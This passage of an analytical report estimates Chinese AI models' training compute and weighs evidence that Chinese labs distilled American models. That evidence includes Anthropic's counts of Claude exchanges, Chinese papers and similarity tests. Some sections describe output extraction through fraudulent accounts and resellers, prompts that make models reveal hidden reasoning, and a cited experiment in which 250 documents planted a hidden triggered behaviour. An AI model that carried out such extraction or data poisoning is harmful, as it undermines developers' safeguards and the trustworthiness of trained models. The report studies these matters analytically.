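| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat 2.0 | about 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

LongCat activates between 33 and 56 billion parameters, depending on how complex the input is, so even its active parameter count is an average. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also convert their result into about 1.7 million chip-days, or a little over a month on Meituan's 50,000 Chinese-made chips. This conversion starts from the first method's result and assumes 30% utilization, so it can't check that method the way DeepSeek's hours do. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took.

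Some developers don't publish a token count. Moonshot gave none for Kimi K3, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham used LongCat's. If that guess is off, the compute estimate is off by the same factor.

### What the formulas leave out

The figures in the table cover only pre-training. In RL, the model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and the developer then trains the model on them, which takes about six. Developers seldom report how many tokens this involved. If they reported the chip-hours, the second method could cover RL, but utilization is even less certain than in pre-training. Denain and Wu assume it is 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix.

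For DeepSeek-V3 the omission seems small, since post-training took only 0.2% of the reported hours. But part of that post-training used outputs from one of DeepSeek's own R1 models to teach V3 to reason, and the table of costs doesn't list the training of that R1 model.

The omission is larger for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RL. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the single model wrote itself. This is distillation in the strict sense, but the teachers are DeepSeek's own models. The estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP excludes the compute for all of these steps.

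DeepSeek's July update of V4-Flash shows how much post-training can matter. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, the architecture and size were the same as in April and the gains came from more post-training. DeepSeek claims that the update clearly beats the April version of V4-Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks, even though V4-Pro had almost four times as much pre-training compute. The parameters-and-tokens formula gives the same result for both versions of V4-Flash. By the SemiAnalysis estimate mentioned earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic should be using about eight times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training by late 2026. If Chinese developers have moved even part of the way toward that ratio, pre-training figures leave out a large part of their total compute.

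The formulas also omit the compute used for generating synthetic training data, failed runs and experiments. DeepSeek and Meituan say they never had to roll back the training runs for V3 and LongCat, respectively, so failures during the final run may add little compute, but experiments add a significant amount. DeepSeek states that its $5.6 million training cost excludes earlier research and tests of architectures, algorithms and data.

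Denain and Wu estimated how large that excluded part is at other companies. MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose their research and development (R&D) spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each company's released models into dollars, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and compared the result with the disclosed spending.

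| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax therefore spent more than three times as much on experiments and other research as on final runs, and Zhipu seven times as much. The final runs' share of spending is less certain for MiniMax, because about 40% of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

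One would expect a follower to need fewer experiments because it can see what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that expectation but Zhipu doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no conclusion from three companies.

Whether to count the compute used for experiments depends on the question. Experiments improve the final model through better methods, so their benefit belongs to the algorithmic factor here, not to training compute. Including them makes the Chinese disadvantage look larger. Based on the figures in the table, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs, but about 35 times as much on total R&D compute. For Zhipu, the ratios are 18 and 23.

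### Company budgets

Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending shows where the tenfold gap between Anthropic and the two Chinese companies comes from. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models for customers). MiniMax spent $180 million on the two combined in the first three quarters, and Zhipu spent $192 million in the first half. At those rates, the two companies together would spend about $620 million in a full year, and Anthropic spent 11 times as much. The ratio for R&D compute alone, which is more relevant to how good the models are, is only about 7. Anthropic's figures rest on press reports, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative.

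Budget figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Unless MiniMax and Zhipu have increased their spending just as fast, the gap is now wider than in 2025.

### R1 and o1

The claim that DeepSeek matched OpenAI with a tenth of the compute often refers to R1 and OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The R1 estimate is reliable by the standards of the field, because most of that compute went into pre-training DeepSeek-V3.

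Epoch calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, token count or chip-hours, so Epoch can't apply either method directly. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and that post-training added relatively little compute. The second assumption is questionable because o1's main novelty was large-scale RL. If post-training had used as much compute as pre-training, the ratio would be 20 instead of 10. If GPT-4o took a third of the compute Epoch assumes, the ratio would be about 3.

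### Chips nobody counts

Chinese developers also have compute that doesn't appear in any public record. They rent chips in data centers abroad, buy smuggled chips and use Chinese-made ones, and developers that get around American rules have a reason to keep quiet about it. This unrecorded compute affects estimates of everything that the formula based on parameters and tokens leaves out, such as RL, synthetic data and experiments. The formula itself gives the same result whichever chips were used.

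The most detailed figures for a Chinese lab come from a leaked transcript of a session in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. According to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-generation chips and that Huawei had allocated it another 16,000 of its own chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic, but Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, treats it as a record of his views. Bloomberg also reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that at least some of it is real.

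If the figure is right, the 20,000 chips running all year at 25% of their 16-bit peak could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 16 times as many as V4-Pro's pre-training took. That would leave plenty of compute for uncounted post-training and experiments. The fleet would still be tiny by American standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about half of them for R&D. The explorer covers five American labs and no Chinese ones.

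It is hard to express Huawei's chips as a number of Nvidia chips, because the ratio depends on the task. The usual unit, the H100-equivalent, is a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Liang reportedly counted four Huawei chips as one of Nvidia's newer ones. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this about right for inference, but estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips in training. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would then be equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia chips for inference and 2,000 or fewer for training. They could plausibly handle much of DeepSeek's post-training, which consists largely of inference. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software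 for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Rented capacity could change these figures considerably. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, so renting a quarter of it would, on paper, add as much compute as the Nvidia fleet that Liang described. Even disclosed budgets can be incomplete. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute, but Zhipu also uses its own hardware, and its figure covers only fees to outside providers.

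The evidence of smuggling is indirect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 100,000 chips, five times DeepSeek's reported 20,000, although part of the money would have paid for other server components. Trade statistics don't show who received any smuggled chips.

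### How large the error is

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its compute estimates by their uncertainty. A "Confident" estimate is accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute is probably known to within a factor of about 1.5. For a Chinese model with published weights and token count, a factor of 2 or 3 seems more realistic once RL is included.

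When comparing the compute of a Chinese and an American model, the American figure is usually less certain. If the Chinese figure could be off by a factor of 3 and the American one by a factor of 10, and the errors are independent, the ratio could be off by a factor of about 13. The GPT-5 figure is speculative. If it alone could be off by a factor of 30, GPT-5 could have used anywhere from half to 470 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. Such extremes are unlikely. The company budgets make a real gap very likely, but they don't show whether it is fivefold or twentyfold for a particular pair of models.

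An error in the compute estimates changes the shares only if it affects one model proportionally more than the other. For example, if both estimates leave out RL, and RL added the same proportion to each model's compute, the ratio is still correct.

Even a factor-of-2 error in the compute estimate can reverse the conclusion, as in the earlier example of a Chinese model that matches an American one with an estimated tenth of the compute and gets a factor of 3 from distillation.

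| Chinese developer's true compute | Gap to close | Distillation | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 20× | 3× (37%) | 6.7× (63%) |
| As estimated | 10× | 3× (48%) | 3.3× (52%) |
| Twice the estimate | 5× | 3× (68%) | 1.7× (32%) |

An analyst who estimates the Chinese developer's compute at half its true value would conclude that distillation and methods contributed about equally, when distillation in fact contributed twice as much. Overestimating the American developer's compute by a factor of 2 has the same effect.

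The error matters much less in a comparison with a much older model. In the earlier example of a model with 10,000 times the compute of an early one, doubling the compute estimate lowers methods' share from 31% to 26% and leaves distillation's at 7%.

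## Evidence of how much US model output was used

How much a Chinese developer gains from distilling American models depends partly on how much of their output it used. Chinese developers seldom disclose this amount for their leading models. The available evidence consists of American developers' counts of requests they traced to Chinese labs, Chinese papers and patents, and similarities between some finished Chinese models and American ones.

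### What the American developers report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which count exchanges (a request to Claude and its reply). The earliest, from February, are in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that three Chinese labs generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for 150,000, or less than 1%. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought coding and tool use (operating other programs), while DeepSeek sought worked reasoning and also had Claude grade answers for RL.

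In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports on a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, again from about 25,000 accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the largest figures. Each daily average below is a total divided by the number of days. For Alibaba and Moonshot, this assumes that Anthropic counted all 92 days from May to July.

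| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Hindustan Times reports a total of more than 180 million messages in five months, and the rows add up to about 190 million. Either total is a little misleading because Anthropic watched some labs for three months and others for two or three weeks. For example, DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

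The September figures also show DeepSeek collecting far more US model output than the February report did. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, responded to the February report in his newsletter Interconnects. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek-V4, and that still seems right. But in July DeepSeek generated 80 times as many in two weeks. Those exchanges came too late for the original V4, which was released in April, but could have been used to train its successors.

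The totals in the three reports rose from 16 million to 190 million exchanges in seven months, but they don't reliably measure growth, because Anthropic doesn't say what period the first figure covers and was later looking at more labs, perhaps with better detection. The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added, but they can be compared. The first amounts to 640,000 exchanges a day. If the September total includes everything from the June letter, at least 122 million exchanges remain for the eight weeks after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic after Anthropic had complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

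In a February memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to free-ride on American labs and said it had been raising the matter privately since soon after R1 came out (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also observed behavior consistent with distillation from several other large Chinese developers and some university labs.

Google's account provides much weaker evidence about China. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini models' reasoning, but it attributes such campaigns to companies and researchers around the world and names no Chinese lab. Google believes it recognized this campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, so the prompts may have yielded little of what the sender wanted. CNAS nevertheless counts them as 1 to 2.5 billion extracted tokens in its evidence on Chinese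 AI.

### From exchanges to tokens

Developers measure training data in tokens, so an analyst has to convert:

tokens = exchanges × tokens per exchange

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February figures. Anthropic hasn't published an average exchange length, so the range is an informed guess. The next table shows totals for each lab under his assumptions and under a much lower one of 1,000 tokens, about the length of a long chatbot answer.

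| Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report (0.15 million) | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot, February report (3.4 million) | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax, February report (13 million) | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| All five labs, September report (190 million) | 190 billion | 1.9 trillion | 4.8 trillion |

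For comparison, the Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of its model Olmo 3, and Lambert thinks ten times that, or 200 billion, would be very reasonable. MiniMax's exchanges would total at least 200 billion tokens if they were 25,000 tokens each, but less than that at 10,000 tokens each and less than 20 billion at 1,000 each.

CNAS makes a similar comparison with DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates was fine-tuned on 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS claims that the February total exceeds this by orders of magnitude even when divided among the three labs. But an equal third of the total is 8 to 21 times R1's data, or roughly one order of magnitude. The labs' actual shares were also far from equal. MiniMax got 20 to 50 times R1's data by Lambert's method, while DeepSeek got less than R1 had used.

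Estimates of the training data also depend on whether repeated tokens are counted. A coding assistant usually sends the whole history of a session back to the model with every new request. If a session has 20 requests and each exchange adds 1,000 tokens of new text, the first exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000. The total is 210,000 tokens, but only 20,000 of them are distinct. Multiplying the number of exchanges by their average length can therefore overstate the training data by a factor of ten when exchanges are long.

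Applying Lambert's assumptions to the September figures gives about 2 to 5 trillion tokens, equivalent to 6 to 14% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro. That would be a very large amount of fine-tuning data, so either the exchanges contained far less new text or the labs used most of them for something other than fine-tuning.

### How far to trust the traffic records

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. In the June letter, it also asked Congress to close the loopholes through which Chinese labs get advanced chips and to penalize labs that distill, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic argued for export controls in the February report as well, writing that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it gave no figure.

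Anthropic also has a reason not to exaggerate. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, connects the Alibaba dispute with Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. A company planning to sell shares gains little by telling investors that rivals can copy its product through ordinary customer accounts.

OpenAI's memo supports the accusation, but OpenAI has the same interests. An investigation in September named Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, but Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as its main champions. Statements from the Chinese side are stronger evidence. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that when American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. CNAS notes that a former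 ByteDance engineer also appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. There is now little reason to doubt that Chinese developers train on American outputs, but claims about how much they use rest almost entirely on Anthropic's word.

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's product plans. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. It could have attributed some requests to the wrong lab, because Chinese labs often go through resellers that serve many customers at once. Anthropic found that some of the accounts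 it attributed to Alibaba were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing exchanges to the wrong Chinese lab doesn't change the total, so it has little effect on an estimate for Chinese AI as a whole, but it could badly distort an estimate for a single model.

Anthropic's records also miss a good deal. Customers can use Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, whose privacy commitments may keep the details of requests from Anthropic. Labs can also get Claude's answers without sending the requests themselves. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime, and none in September for MiniMax, the largest user in February. The totals cover only Claude, but the same labs can also query OpenAI's and Google's models.

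Much of the traffic that Anthropic counted may never have become training text. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but it is unclear how many it discarded. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text that it had already collected, so counting both the original and the cleaned version would count the same material twice. It also had Claude judge answers and filter data. A grade contains hardly any text to imitate, though it may still be useful for training. Alibaba's engineers used Claude to build training infrastructure, much as any software company might.

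At 25,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would amount to 575 billion tokens. But if only a quarter of them were answers meant for training, Moonshot kept half of those after checking their quality, and each contained 5,000 tokens of new text, about 14 billion tokens would be left for training, one-fortieth as many. The assumptions behind the lower figure are invented, but nothing Anthropic has published rules them out.

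Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows, but labs' requests to Claude may reveal how they train their models. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Even then, Anthropic would know that a lab used the data, but not how much worse the model would have been without it. Lambert warns that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student model worse, and he considers the quantity of data a crude measure of its impact.

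### What Chinese documents add

Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings in November 2026. These records are valuable because Chinese researchers wrote them, mostly for purposes unrelated to the dispute with Washington. The article, as carried by The Straits Times, describes three of the papers.

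In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for AI agents that work together on programming problems. They used these plans to train a smaller model to do the planning.

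The number of requests is a poor guide to the amount of training data. The Shanghai project, for example, discarded some answers and used others twice, ending up with about two examples for each answer it kept. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this reuse is the attraction for developers short of chips, because they can train repeatedly on the result of one expensive query.

The papers show that the practice has spread well beyond a few secretive teams. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications, summarized in SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), found the practice at several institutions linked to the Chinese military. But the three papers describe smaller models, or a Qwen model that others had already trained, and the only one that gives exact numbers used about 10,000 examples. They reveal little about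 how much US model output went into a flagship model such as Kimi K3.

People with inside knowledge also disagree. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave a figure for distillation's contribution.

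### Traces in the finished models

Chinese models sometimes say that they are Claude or ChatGPT. A language model learns its name only from training, so a wrong name means that its training data included text from or about another model. Yusuf Mahmood infers much more than this in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to Congress for the America First Policy Institute. He argues that DeepSeek-V3 often calls itself ChatGPT because DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models on a substantial scale.

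If a model gives another model's name as its own, that doesn't show how much of the other model's output was in its training data. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online since 2022, and any developer that trains on the web will collect some of them. A small number may be enough to cause the mistake. Later in the same testimony, Mahmood cites experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in a model with 13 billion parameters, and larger models didn't need more. A hidden behavior with a special trigger isn't the same as a mistaken name, but the result suggests that a tiny part of the training text can have a conspicuous effect. A developer can also distill on a large scale and prevent the mistake by deleting every sentence in which the teacher gives its name.

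The value of any such trace depends on how often it would appear without distillation:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × P(trace if distilled) / P(trace if not distilled)

If 80% of distilled models sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and 40% of other models do so too because of what was in their web training data, then seeing a model do this doubles the odds that it was distilled. That would raise a 50% probability of distillation to 67%. If only 4% of other models did so, it would raise the probability to 95%. The rate among other models is the harder one to measure, because it requires a set of models that were certainly not trained on another model's output, and since 2023 the web has contained too much AI text for anyone to be sure of that.

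In a similarity test, the tester gives many models the same prompts and measures how alike their answers are in wording, structure and reasoning. Any two language models will resemble each other somewhat, so the tester looks for a Chinese model that is closer to one particular American model than to the rest. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined a similarity test with prompts designed to make a model contradict its stated identity. For the similarity test, a judge model scored how closely each model's answers resembled those of an OpenAI model. Most well-known models scored high, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

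The test doesn't distinguish models very well, because most of them look distilled on it. Lee and colleagues also found that base models, which have not been through post-training, looked more distilled than finished ones. We would expect the opposite if the resemblance came mainly from fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. The finding fits better with the resemblance coming from AI-written text in the pre-training data, which a developer may have generated on purpose or picked up from the web.

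Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones. Distillation by their developers would explain this, but the resemblance can also arise indirectly. A lab may have learned from another Chinese model whose developer had distilled Claude, in which case the capability still comes from an American model, though the lab itself sent it no requests. A lab may also have bought data from a vendor that sells to American labs too, or the people a vendor pays to write model answers may ask ChatGPT for help. In those cases the capability may not come from distillation by any lab.

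Similarity scores also don't convert naturally into tokens or capability. Training on a small set of examples can change a model's tone and common phrases without making it better at mathematics, while training on a million grades from Claude could improve its mathematics without changing its style. A more informative test would combine similarity scores with evidence of traffic to Claude. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. If MiniMax's next model resembled that version of Claude much more than its previous model did, and models from similar developers without such traffic showed no change, it would be hard to attribute the resemblance to text from the web.

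### Uneven capabilities

Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding than on abstract puzzles. CNAS gives the examples of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. The difference arises either because coding is easier to distill or because developers with few chips concentrate on skills customers pay for. A student model can learn from thousands of written-out bug fixes, while puzzles that are each meant to require a new idea offer less to copy.

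The two explanations are linked because a lab that distills will ask the teacher model for help with its commercial priorities. The traffic confirms this, since MiniMax and Moonshot asked Claude for coding and tool use, which Anthropic also sells. Lambert suggests another cause, that Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently and so appear somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

Skills for which distillation and shared priorities predict different results would be more useful evidence. Distillation should also transfer things no developer would train for deliberately, such as a teacher model's characteristic mistakes on obscure questions. A developer that merely set the same priorities would have no reason to reproduce those mistakes.

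Mahmood draws a similar inference from the fact that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones for years. He considers it highly unlikely that independent innovation would produce such a consistent gap. But the gap has varied between four and 14 months by Epoch AI's measure, so it has not been very consistent. Chinese developers also read American papers, see which products succeed and buy chips of much the same design a little later. Any of these could keep them a few months behind even if they had never distilled an American model.

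## What training on a stronger model's outputs buys

How much a Chinese developer's models improve from training on American models' outputs depends on how much output the developer collects, what it does with that output, and how well its own models could have done the same job as the American ones. Some experiments measure the improvement directly, but most of them train models far smaller than the leading Chinese ones.

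### Four uses of a teacher

CNAS distinguishes four uses of a teacher model: writing synthetic data, supplying worked reasoning, cleaning data and grading answers. Each can help at several stages of training.

| Use | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Text on subjects the web covers badly | Example requests and responses | New problems, and tests to check answers |
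| Worked reasoning | Solutions with every step written out | The same, as examples to imitate | A better starting point |
| Data cleaning | Removes duplicates and junk | Removes examples with subtle errors | Removes faulty problems |
| Grading | Picks out the most useful text | Selects the best of several answers | Rewards answers that no program can check |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes all four, with DeepSeek's own models as teachers. DeepSeek-V2.5, an older model, wrote programs that generated test cases for about 7,700 programming-contest problems. R1-Zero, an experimental model that had learned to reason through RL alone, supplied worked solutions. DeepSeek-V3 cleaned these up, for instance by translating reasoning that mixed Chinese and English into the language of the question. V3 also graded answers by comparing them with a reference solution.

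A developer can therefore do all of this without an American model. Using an American model as the teacher helps only to the extent that its outputs are better than those of the developer's own best model, and that gap shrinks as the developer catches up. The size of the gap also depends on the task. CNAS points out that almost any model can check a simple sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a whole codebase has been correctly converted to another programming language.

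In Interconnects, Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A lab with no training process for some skill can improve massively by distilling the model that is best at it. But he thinks most distillation is the routine work of refining data the lab already has. He also describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, since the teacher model runs on someone else's chips.

The newsletter Interconnected describes distillation mainly as a way to get data. American labs pay specialized vendors for material that experts write and grade, and China has no comparable industry. The newsletter therefore argues that independent labs such as Moonshot need distillation more than labs inside large companies, which can use data from their own products. That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic has named Alibaba, a large company, as the heaviest user of Claude.

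### The R1 experiments

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on about 800,000 examples. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and each model went through them two or three times. DeepSeek did no RL on these models, although it expected RL to improve them substantially.

The examples have mixed origins, although the paper describes them as R1's. An intermediate version of R1 generated most of the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing and translation, and came largely from the data and methods behind DeepSeek-V3.

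The table gives the percentage of problems each student model solved. AIME is a competition for American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
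| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Epoch AI appears to be mistaken when it says in a footnote that this was distillation in the strict sense, with access to the teacher's probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text and never mentions those probabilities. Qwen and Llama also split text into different tokens than DeepSeek's models, so matching probabilities token by token would have been awkward.

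The mistake matters because customers of Claude or ChatGPT get only text. If the Qwen students learned this much from text alone, a Chinese developer doesn't need an American model's probabilities to gain a lot from training on its outputs. But the Qwen students were trained on the teacher's full reasoning, at an average of about 6,100 tokens per mathematics example. American developers often hide their models' reasoning, so a Chinese lab will usually get less than the Qwen students did, although CNAS notes that some prompts can get a model to reveal it.

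DeepSeek also tested whether a student model could have done as well without a teacher. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, coding and science problems instead of on R1's examples.

| 32-billion-parameter Qwen | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation only | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

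Distillation produced better results than RL on every test, and it probably took less compute. Each RL step used 512 attempts, so 10,000 steps used about 5 million. If an attempt averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, generating the attempts and training on them took about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. Distillation with two or three passes through 4.3 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹, less than a third as many. Neither figure includes the compute used to create the teacher.

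This is the clearest published evidence that training on a stronger model's outputs can beat reinforcement learning (RL), but the result may not hold for much larger models. When DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their answers grew longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model did better, scoring 22.3% after RL, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. RL worked far better on DeepSeek-V3's base model, which has 671 billion parameters. A teacher model would therefore probably help the developer of a flagship model less than the comparison at 32 billion parameters suggests.

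### From test scores to compute

To express such results as a compute-equivalent gain, an analyst plots scores against pre-training compute for models without a teacher, then finds how many times as much compute such a model would need to match the student. If scores rise by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the teacher adds Δ points, the gain is 10^(Δ/b). For example, a teacher that adds 20 points is equivalent to about 6 times as much compute on a test where models without a teacher gain 25 points per tenfold increase, but 100 times as much on a test where they gain only 10.

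Epoch AI estimated that matching the GPQA scores of the models distilled from R1 would have taken several times as much pre-training compute without distillation, and matching their MATH scores would have taken at least hundreds of times as much.

The difference is probably due partly to most students scoring above 90% on MATH-500, where further improvement is slow and even a small gain would take a lot of extra compute to match. In addition, about 49% of DeepSeek's training examples were mathematics problems, while only 1.3% came from the category for physics, chemistry and biology, the subjects that GPQA covers. GPQA also requires factual knowledge, which a student gets mostly from pre-training, so examples of careful reasoning help less.

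The MATH figure also overstates the teacher's contribution because the students learned to reason at length before answering, which improves scores whether a model learns it from a teacher or through RL. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 62%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 25%. On MATH-500, the RL-trained Qwen model was less than three points behind the distilled one. Most of the gain on MATH therefore probably comes from reasoning, which the developer could have achieved without a teacher. Long reasoning also makes the finished model slower and more expensive to run, which a measure of training compute doesn't include.

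Because results on the two tests differ so much, Epoch AI looked for cases in which a model kept about 95% of the original's performance across many fields. Even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student reaches that level only on MATH-500, where it gets 97% of R1's score, compared with 91% on AIME and 87% on GPQA.

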